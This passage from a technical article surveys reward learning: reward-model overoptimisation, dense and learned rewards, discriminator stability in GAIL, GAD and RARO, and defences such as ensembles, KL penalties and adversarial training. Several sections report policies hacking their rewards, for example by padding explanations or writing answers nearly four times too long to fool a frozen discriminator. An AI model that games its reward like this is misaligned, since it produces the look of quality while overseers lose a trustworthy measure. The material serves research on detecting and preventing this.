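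| 15% noise in each feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the flawed reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. Rewarding recall alone led to the same behaviour.

The decision-only reward checks whether an explanation states the right decision but doesn't check the reasons it gives. Nearly every explanation passed, so the explanations in a group usually received the same reward. As a result, the run had no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, and the true reward barely changed. A very high selection error therefore does limited damage if it rarely affects an update.

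The recall-only reward and the reward with 15% noise had similar selection errors but failed in different ways. The noise led the model away from good explanations, but not toward any particular shortcut. The optimistic rewards gave extra reward for padding, which the model could easily add. In the main set of runs, optimistic errors did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error and the same share of steps with a learning signal.

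The language-model judge was the only learned reward in the experiment, and it did no measurable harm. At the start of training it overrated the model's explanations, giving them an average score of 0.884 when the true average was 0.731. But it ranked explanations fairly well, and on the separate audit its scores were slightly too low. The other rewards were hand-written, so most of these results concern flawed rewards in general. They suggest that a designer should test how well a learned reward ranks answers and whether it overrates anything the policy can easily produce.

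The exact figures are unlikely to apply elsewhere. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the relation between selection error and damage after the main runs, and they tested several rewards in only one run each. They then repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten more runs, using different software, various training settings and, in some runs, another small model. The damage was positive in all ten but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the main runs, and they could not explain the difference. Optimistic errors again did more harm, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. All the models were small, and clear evidence of damage comes from only one type of task.

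The team also tried training on 14 real access policies, but these were so easy that even the exact reward gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps. When they tested the earlier models on real policies without further training, the padding persisted. The model trained on the sufficiency reward still cited nearly every relevant feature (recall 0.965), but its precision of 0.702 was tied for the lowest of any model. Its combined score of 0.779 was the highest, though the differences between models were within the margin of error. Padding barely lowered the combined score on these policies, so the score no longer showed the problem as it had during training.

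## How far a learned reward can be optimised before it fails

Rewards for idling or for empty steps are wrong from the first update. A learned reward can also work well at first and fail later, once the policy has moved towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. When it fails depends mainly on how accurate the reward model is and how far the policy moves from its starting point.

### Why a high score also selects for errors

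Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true reward plus an error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, an answer with score s has an expected true reward of

s × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

where V_true and V_error are the variances of the true reward and the error. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. The errors average zero over all answers, but not over the answers with the highest scores.

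Reinforcement learning makes the same selection gradually. GRPO makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average, and the update is the same whether the answer was better or the reward model overrated it.

Splitting the score into a dense reward doesn't change this by itself. If each of ten steps has a true reward and an independent error, each with a variance of 0.1, the total true reward and total error again each have a variance of 1, and half of a high score is still error. A dense reward does worse if the errors have a common cause, such as a reward model that overrates a confident tone. Ten identical errors add up to a variance of 10 instead of 1, so only 9% of a high score reflects true reward. A policy may also be able to collect the same error repeatedly by adding steps.

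In this simple model, the true reward keeps rising with the score, though more slowly, but in practice it can fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn to prefer length, and the policy will then write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments.

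### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

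"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested two ways of optimising the proxy score. The first, best-of-n selection, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

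If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score R closely follows

- **best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data, and a larger β makes the gain disappear sooner. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d, so the slope is α − β log d − β. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

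With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the best-of-n gain, d(α − βd), peaks at 0.5 when d = 1. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about six answers. At d = 2, or about 150 answers, the gain has fallen to zero, and the chosen answer is no better on average than one picked at random.

With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. Gao and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for each method, so this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better. They also warn that KL is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same amount of optimisation, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. At the same proxy score, the methods gave more similar results, though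 reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimised further. As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly, while α for reinforcement learning stayed almost constant. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training for four epochs on the same comparisons didn't.

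Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy at about the same rate. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues caution that the formulas may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

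They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four stages would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and the formula cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so it would not remove the kind of error that α captures, such as random noise in the scores.

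All these proxies gave each finished answer a single score, so over-optimisation doesn't require a dense reward. These experiments can't show whether a dense reward would fail sooner. Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines at high KL for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy directly on preference comparisons.

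The gold model is also only a substitute for human labellers. If labellers prefer answers that merely look right, even a perfect model of their choices will reward those answers, and an experiment with a gold model can't detect this.

### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, they argue that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

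√min(log M, K)

The K part supports the earlier finding that the gain initially grows with the square root of KL. Suppose answers have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy chooses among them without knowing those rewards. For any positive number t, the gain from moving by K is at most

K/t + tσ²/2

Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this limit as small as possible and gives σ√(2K).

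The number of comparisons separately limits how much optimisation can raise the reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. The best of 2M normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ is, on average, no more than about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. Even if every compared answer were relevant to the new prompt, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, or about 37%.

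This suggests allowing a KL divergence of around log M, which is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. A much smaller KL wastes some of the information in the data, and a much larger one risks over-optimisation. These figures are rough because usually only some of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a newer gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

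The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy. With noise-free labels, √log M fit significantly better for the two larger proxies, but with noisy labels, log M fit slightly better. All the fits were somewhat worse with noisy labels, explaining about 95% to 96% of the variation, but the gain still grew slowly with the amount of data.

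The new formula complements the earlier curves. It describes the largest gain that the data can support, while Gao and colleagues' curves also describe the decline after the peak. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a method that reweights existing answers to approximate training with a KL penalty, but did not train any policies with reinforcement learning. With 8,192 answers per prompt, neither method can go beyond a KL divergence of about 9, so the formula is still untested on longer reinforcement learning runs.

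### When a frozen reward has to train a new policy

A reward model can produce one good policy and still fail to train another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this on the HalfCheetah running task in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a reward model and a policy together, using 2,000 comparisons of short stretches of the policy's behaviour. A program made the comparisons using the task's true reward. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch.

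McKinney and colleagues varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training between rounds of comparisons, the original policy performed better, but the new policies performed worse. Each setting had ten reward-learning runs, with five new policies for each run.

This is probably because a well-trained policy mostly produces good behaviour, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. In the corridor, comparisons from an agent that always walks right would never include a step left. The reward model would have to extrapolate the value of that step, which a new agent would take half the time.

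An experiment showed these guesses on a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policy rarely visited the other room, and some of the reward models gave high scores to worthless cells there. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

This problem differs somewhat from the decline after a peak, because a new policy can go wrong before it has optimised the reward very far. It starts in situations that the reward model has hardly seen. Reusable rewards can still work. Mu and colleagues' stage classifiers, whose training data included failed attempts at every stage, successfully trained new robot policies.

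*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) repeats the retraining test with a different kind of reward, made by adding a learned correction to a flawed reward written by hand. In one task, the original reward is the average speed of traffic on a motorway. A policy can raise it by using self-driving cars to block a slip road so that other cars can't join.

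The method trains a policy on the current reward, then uses preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's to update the correction to the original reward. The training loss keeps the correction small where the original reward already ranks two episodes correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the loss favours lowering the reward for the worse episode over raising it for the better one.

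New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable return in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment. Longer training improved the results for pandemic policy and did not worsen them for traffic control. For insulin treatment, performance eventually declined when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair.

A learned correction can therefore pass the test that McKinney and colleagues' rewards failed. But the tasks were different, the team used only three random seeds, and a program again provided the preferences. The hand-written part of the reward may also have helped, because it gives a new policy some guidance in situations that the comparisons didn't cover.

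### Updating the discriminator with the policy

A discriminator trained alongside the policy is retrained much more often, after every batch. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one to train smaller language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. GPT-5-Chat provides only text, not the probabilities behind it, so the usual approach is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers.

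Their method is called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an added output that gives a single score after the last token of an answer. The reward is therefore learned, terminal and continually updated. One round of training works like this:

1. The student writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The discriminator scores each answer, and GRPO uses these scores as rewards to update the student.
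3. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each with one of the student's answers and the same teacher answer.

The discriminator's loss for each pair is

−log σ(D_teacher − D_student)

where D is the score and σ is the logistic function. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69. This is the loss commonly used for human preferences, except that the teacher's answer always counts as the better one.

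Before this loop begins, both models warm up for one epoch. The student trains on the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The full run used 200,000 prompts and lasted three epochs, or about 2,400 steps including the warm-up.

Chi and colleagues tested five student models with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows their scores on 500 held-out chat prompts. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on the same prompts, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

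| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | GAD | GAD answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 tokens |

GAD also beat fine-tuning on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes made the student worse. In human comparisons with three of the students, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost every case. The human comparisons are useful support because an automatic judge might favour GAD's longer answers.

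Students trained with GAD scored higher than fine-tuned students but copied fewer of the teacher's exact phrases. In a small artificial task, GAD concentrated the student's probability on the teacher outputs that the student could reproduce, while fine-tuning spread it over all the teacher's outputs.

Warming up both the student and the discriminator helped. The 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7 without its own warm-up, and to 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. A larger discriminator didn't help. For the 3-billion-parameter student, using GAIL's ordinary classification loss lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.9.

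### What the frozen-discriminator comparison can show

Chi and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator as the reward. They fine-tuned a student for one epoch, trained the discriminator on its answers for two epochs, and then stopped updating it. After about 300 steps, the student began to hack the reward by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, nearly four times the teacher's average. Chi and colleagues report that GAD, which keeps updating the discriminator, remained stable for thousands of steps with no sign of reward hacking. However, by their own figures, a standard run has only about 1,600 steps after the warm-up.

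This is the most direct evidence so far that continual retraining can prevent a failure. Both discriminators learned from the same teacher's answers and each gave one score at the end, so the timing of the reward can't explain the difference.

But one comparison can't show that updated rewards are generally safer than frozen ones. The frozen discriminator had learned to recognise one student's answers, and that student then changed. A preference model trained on answers of varying quality from several models might have lasted longer. The paper doesn't mention repeating the comparison with other random seeds, and it doesn't test a reward model that is refreshed only occasionally.

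The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, which also gave the frozen reward little protection against over-optimisation. Chi and colleagues did not test whether a stronger penalty or an earlier stop would have prevented the long answers. For their main results, they chose the saved model with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths. GAD controlled length much better than the frozen reward did, but its answers were still 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's on the main test set. Other settings or longer runs could also make the joint training unstable.

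### Defences for a fixed reward model

Freezing the reward model is simpler than retraining it, and there are several ways to optimise against a frozen model for longer before it fails. The most common is a KL penalty, but in the best direct measurement of its effect, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, while the proxy score overstated the gain by more. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

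Penalising distance from a starting or reference policy also makes sense only if that policy is worth staying near. In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, repairing the reward worked better than keeping the policy close to a mediocre reference policy, even when they used the best of several distance measures.

Early stopping offers much the same protection more directly, but the designer needs an independent measure of the true reward to know when to stop, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. This measure could come from a small sample of human judgements or a verifier on some of the tasks.

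The stopping point needn't be exact. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5, but the designer estimates β as 0.4 and so stops reinforcement learning at d = 4.48 instead of 2.72, a KL divergence of 20 instead of 7.4. The gain would be 1.12, more than four-fifths of the maximum of 1.36. For repaired rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies used during the repair.

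Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and average their scores. If five models have independent errors, averaging reduces the error variance to a fifth. In the example with equal variances, an answer with an average score of 3 would then have an expected true reward of 2.5 instead of 1.5. Averaging does not reduce errors that all five models share, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some.

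On McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, an ensemble of five reward models removed the retraining failures. Every new policy did at least as well as the original, because averaging reduced the false high scores in the unfamiliar room. The result is clear but comes from one small environment. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, states more cautiously that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

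The reward model itself can also be made harder to fool. In February 2026, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, proposed training it on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to produce a wrong score. They treat the policy as an adversary that searches for such inputs during training. Their alterations include misspellings, swapped words and unrelated sentences inserted into an answer. None of these should make an answer better, so the training loss includes a penalty of

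max(0, score of altered answer − score of original)²

If inserting an unrelated sentence raises an answer's score from 1.0 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.16. If the score stays the same or falls, there is no penalty. The method also makes small changes to the numbers that represent each token and trains the model to keep its preferences correct.

Tamber and colleagues report that combining these methods reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning and produced better-aligned models. This result is more promising than success against artificial attacks alone. But they also found that protection against one kind of alteration often didn't carry over to others, and a policy may learn to use one the designer didn't include, such as fluent padding or a flattering tone.

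Tamber and colleagues describe Adv-RM, a 2025 method that trains a separate policy to find poor answers that the reward model scores highly, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. The designer can find some loopholes this way before freezing the reward model, though a later policy may still find others.

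## Whether alternating updates settle

A discriminator that keeps training can respond to loopholes that nobody found in advance, but its updates also change the reward while the policy is learning from it. Each policy update in turn changes the data the discriminator has to classify. The two may settle once the policy matches the reference behaviour, or they may keep changing in response to each other indefinitely.

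### A game with two numbers

*Which Training Methods for GANs Do Actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a tiny example to show how the second outcome arises. GANs (generative adversarial networks) train an image generator against a discriminator, much as GAIL trains a policy.

In the linear form of the example, the reference behaviour is always the number 0 and the policy always outputs the number p. The discriminator has one parameter, q, and gives any output x the score qx. A higher score means that x looks more like the policy's output, so the policy's reward is −qp. The discriminator's training widens the gap between the policy's score, qp, and the reference's score, which is always 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, both sides update at the same time:

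p ← p − 0.1q

q ← q + 0.1p

When p and q are both 0, the policy matches the reference and nothing changes. The table shows what happens when they start at p = 1 and q = 0.

| Step | p | q | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 139 | 0.56 | 1.92 | 2.00 |

By step 16, p is almost at 0, the correct value, but q has grown to 1.08 and pushes p past it. By the time q has fallen back to about zero, p is further from 0 than it was at the start.

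The growth follows from squaring and adding the two updates:

(p − 0.1q)² + (q + 0.1p)² = 1.01 (p² + q²)

The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, each step and doubles in about 139 steps. A learning rate of 0.01 slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. If the updates alternate, so that q's update is computed from the new p, the pair circles indefinitely at roughly the same distance.

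A penalty on large values of q can stop this. If the discriminator also pays (λ/2)q², its update becomes

q ← q + 0.1(p − λq)

| Penalty weight λ | Result with simultaneous updates |
|---|---|
| 0 | Distance doubles every 139 steps |
| 0.1 | Circles for ever |
| 1 | Distance halves about every 15 steps |
| 10 | Distance halves about every 68 steps |

With λ = 1, the distance is below 0.01 after 100 steps. A weak penalty is not enough, and a very strong one keeps q so small that the policy gets little guidance. The score is qx, so its slope is q, and penalizing q is the simplest case of a gradient penalty, which discourages a discriminator from changing its output steeply.

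The cycling in this game comes only from how the two sides react to each other, since neither makes mistakes or has noisy data. Real training adds other problems.

### When the discriminator is too accurate or not accurate enough

The discriminator in the game always has a slope the policy can follow, but a real classifier may separate the expert's actions from the policy's so completely that D is close to 0 for everything the policy does. GAIL's reward is then close to 0 for every action, so the policy learns almost nothing.

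How much guidance the learned reward still gives depends partly on its formula. Suppose the discriminator's output D is 0.01 for one action and 0.001 for another. With −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.010 and 0.001, a difference of only 0.009. With log D, they are −4.6 and −6.9, a difference of 2.3.

An undertrained discriminator causes the opposite problem, because its rewards are mostly noise. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies this in tasks where the reward comes from a classifier trained together with the policy. The policy has to learn from the classifier's noisy rewards, and while it is still poor, it gives the classifier poor data to learn from.

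Taking the logarithm of the probability amplifies the noise, especially when the probability is low. If the right probability is 0.1 and the classifier's estimates range from 0.05 to 0.15, a logarithmic reward varies by 1.10. With the same range of error around 0.8, it varies by only 0.13. Li and colleagues therefore proposed a clipped reward that is linear in the probability, so that an error of a given size has the same effect at every probability. They found that it made training more stable on several kinds of task.

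Giving the discriminator a head start can help with this, as the warm-up did in GAD, but too long a head start risks the first problem.

### Testing the discriminator with the policy held still

When the policy and the discriminator are both changing, it is hard to tell which one is making the reward unstable. In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) used an adversarial motion prior (AMP) to teach a simulated humanoid to walk, then paused updates to the policy and observed the discriminator alone.

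In one test, the policy was trained for 2, 5 or 10 million samples and then frozen while the discriminator kept training. The frozen policy's rewards still varied widely from one run of the policy to the next. They varied less when the policy had trained for longer, probably because its movements were closer to the recordings.

This is consistent with an unreliable reward, but some of the variation may come from the movements, because a frozen policy still moves a little differently each time. Scoring the same recorded movements with successive versions of the discriminator would have isolated the variation caused by changes in the discriminator.

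The test for perfect discrimination is more convincing. The team stopped the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator to tell the policy's movements from 74 recorded clips. In every case, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, and its outputs for the policy's movements dropped to zero. In normal training, the discriminator has less time to catch up before the policy changes again, which may be one reason the method works at all.

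NEAR, an alternative from Diwan and colleagues, learns its reward from the recordings before the policy starts training. It adds random noise to the recorded movements and trains a network to estimate how close a movement is to the originals. With a lot of noise, even a clumsy movement gets a useful reward. As the policy improves, the algorithm switches to versions of the reward learned with less noise, which are more demanding.

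If moving targets were the main obstacle, NEAR should have done much better than AMP. The table shows the average error in body position, in metres, with the standard deviation across five training runs.

| Motion (recorded clips) | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
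| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

AMP matched or beat NEAR on five of the six motions, and its results varied less between runs on five of them. NEAR matched the recordings' smoothness more closely on four. AMP's performance fluctuated during training, and one walking policy got visibly worse before the end. But NEAR's reward also changes whenever the noise level does, and its returns often fell at those points.

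This comparison used AMP with a gradient penalty, so these results are for a regularised discriminator. Diwan and colleagues say it remains unclear why adversarial methods do so well despite the problems they found. I think their results show that a discriminator can be erratic from step to step and still lead to a good policy.

### A search for a better reward formula

Most work on stability tries to improve the discriminator. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) instead searched for a better way to turn the discriminator's output into a reward.

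They started with four known formulas, including GAIL's and AIRL's. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined pairs of formulas into new ones, and each new formula served as the reward for training a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. The search kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best was

r = 0.5 × σ(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

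where x = log(D/(1 − D)). Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method DAIL.

| D | GAIL's reward | DAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.88 | 2.13 | 0.86 |

DAIL's reward never exceeds 1 and is almost zero for actions that clearly don't look like the expert's. GAIL's reward is still 0.13 at D = 0.12, a level that Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random play. They argue that these small rewards make GAIL's reward noisier. Two simpler S-shaped formulas with the same bounds did worse than DAIL, so the bounds alone don't explain the improvement.

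On Space Invaders, DAIL's normalised return was 12.5% higher than GAIL's. DAIL's formula also worked on tasks outside the search. Over 16 runs per task, it clearly beat the four original formulas on two other simplified Atari games. On five simulated robot tasks, its average was significantly higher than theirs, although AIRL had a slightly higher median.

The smaller advantage on the robot tasks may have to do with episode length. Episodes there had a fixed length, unlike in the games, so agents trained with AIRL or log D couldn't end them early to avoid negative rewards. DAIL's reward is always positive, so it favours long episodes, as GAIL's does. An agent that idles for 100 steps at D = 0.5 earns 25, while one that succeeds in ten steps at D = 0.9 earns only 8.9. This preference usually suits these games, where staying alive tends to help.

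### Penalties on the discriminator

The two-number game suggests that a penalty on the discriminator should help. In the largest test of this, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on simulated control tasks. According to the summary in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), penalties and similar restrictions could matter a great deal, especially on harder tasks, but their effect depended on the rest of the algorithm.

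Chirra and colleagues later tried several of these restrictions on three of their games, with settings taken from the 2021 study. Weight decay pulls the discriminator's parameters towards zero, an entropy bonus discourages very confident outputs, and spectral normalisation limits how sharply each layer's output can change with its input. In the table, 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the expert's.

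| Restriction on the discriminator | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL did best with no restriction, while DAIL did best with weight decay. Retuning might change the order, but a designer can't assume that adding a standard penalty will help.

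Zhou and colleagues' own contribution, from September 2026, is a theorem about an algorithm with two penalties. One is the usual KL penalty on the policy. The other applies to the learned reward r:

(α/2) × [ω × average r² on the expert's steps + (1 − ω) × average r² on the policy's steps]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and ω, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two kinds of step. This penalty plays the same role as the penalty on q. In each round, the algorithm plans a policy for the current reward, runs one episode, and adjusts the reward by a limited amount.

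The theorem concerns the gap from equilibrium, which is zero when neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone. After K episodes, and with N expert recordings, the gap is at most of the order of

1/K + 1/N

up to logarithmic factors. To make the gap ten times smaller, the algorithm needs about ten times as many episodes and recordings. Many earlier guarantees for adversarial imitation required a hundred times as many. The 1/N term also means that extra practice can't make up for having too few recordings.

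The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Episodes have a fixed maximum length, and learned rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- The set of possible rewards is convex, so any average of two allowed rewards is also allowed.
- The value functions must be able to represent the result of every planning step exactly.
- The algorithm adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, based on how much the possible value functions disagree about them. This is hard to compute for a large neural network.
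- Both penalties stay fixed and above zero. As either approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

The gap also includes the penalties, so a small gap doesn't guarantee that the policy performs almost as well as the expert. Zhou and colleagues point out that other researchers have proved that no method can, in general, achieve such a fast rate for ordinary imitation of an expert who sometimes acts at random.

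The theorem also does not show that the last policy is good, because it covers a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random for each episode. In the two-number game with turns, for example, p circles forever and almost every value is wrong, yet its average over 1,000 steps is within about 0.01 of the correct value, zero.

### A critic that can declare a tie

The same stability problems arise with language models. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) combines several remedies in a method called RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization). RARO learns from questions with expert answers, without a verifier. Its discriminator, called a critic, reasons in words before it decides. A single language model acts as both policy and critic, with different prompts.

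One round of training on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, works like this:

1. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer, 16 times.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's, without knowing which is which. It either names the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic names the policy's answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
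4. The critic also practises on a mixture of pairs. Half are new, and half come from a replay buffer that stores all the earlier answers. It earns 1 for naming the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake.
5. A GRPO update trains the model on both jobs at once.

Comparing an answer with an expert's is most useful late in training. A critic that sees only one good answer can't easily tell who wrote it, so it guesses and the rewards become random. If it sees both answers, it can at least check whether they agree.

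When the policy's answer is identical to the expert's, a critic that can't declare a tie has to guess. The policy then earns 0 or 1 by luck, and GRPO reinforces some correct answers while discouraging others. Allowing ties means every such answer can earn 0.6. A tie is also the critic's best choice whenever its chance of being right is below 55%. In training, the critic came to declare a tie about 70% of the time.

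Cai and colleagues found that without a replay buffer, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to an old one once the critic had forgotten it. The buffer counters this by continuing to train the critic on old answers, while the policy learns only from new ones.

The team removed the parts one at a time, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Version | DeepMath accuracy |
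|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.6% |
| RARO without replay buffer | 35.4% |
| RARO without critic reasoning | 35.9% |
| RARO without pairwise comparison | 36.9% |
| RARO without tie option | 38.6% |
| RARO with separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| GRPO with a verifier | 50.9% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of test questions, not counting variation between training runs. The evidence for the buffer is therefore fairly good, but the separate effects of ties and the shared model are uncertain.

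The training curves are further evidence for the buffer. Without it, the critic's reward began to fluctuate sharply after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output a tie every time, which ended learning. A critic that didn't reason also ended up outputting constant ties. Without pairwise comparison, the policy's reward was much noisier.

RARO beat every other method that didn't use a verifier, but models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters still scored 6.7 to 9.6 points lower with RARO than when trained with a verifier. The gap was smaller on Countdown, a number puzzle, where RARO reached 54.4% and training with a verifier reached 57.7%. RARO also needed more training steps, and each step took 15% to 32% longer.

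Poetry is a better example of what RARO is for, since no program can check a poem. With GPT-5 as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's poems beat the human originals 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. But even with the full set of remedies, which produced steady training on mathematics, the rewards for both roles kept oscillating. The score on held-out prompts also oscillated, although it trended upwards.

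### Remembering earlier failures

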